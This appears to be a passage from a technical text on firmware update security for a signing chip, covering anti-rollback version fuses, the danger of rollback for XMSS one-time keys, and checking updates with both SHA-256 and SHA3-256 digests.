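The chip also has to reject older firmware from then on. If the owner could reinstall it, the chip would again sign chains made with the broken hash, and its signatures would be valid. A common defence is to store the lowest permitted version number in fuses, which the chip can blow but never restore. The maker should raise that number only after the new firmware has run successfully, because otherwise a faulty update could leave the chip with no working firmware it is allowed to run.

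Rollback is even more dangerous if the chip uses a hash-based signature such as XMSS, which Coratger and colleagues propose for Ethereum. An XMSS key consists of many one-time keys, and signing two different messages with the same one-time key can let an attacker forge a signature. An owner who rolled the chip back to an earlier state could make it reuse a one-time key. The chip must therefore save the position of the next unused key before it releases each signature.

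The update mechanism needs a second way to check new firmware. In Petrie and Aarne's sample code, the chip approves an update by its SHA-256 digest. If SHA-256 itself failed, an attacker might prepare two firmware images with the same digest, get the harmless one approved and install the other. A chip that also checks a SHA3-256 digest could still safely install the update that replaces SHA-256.
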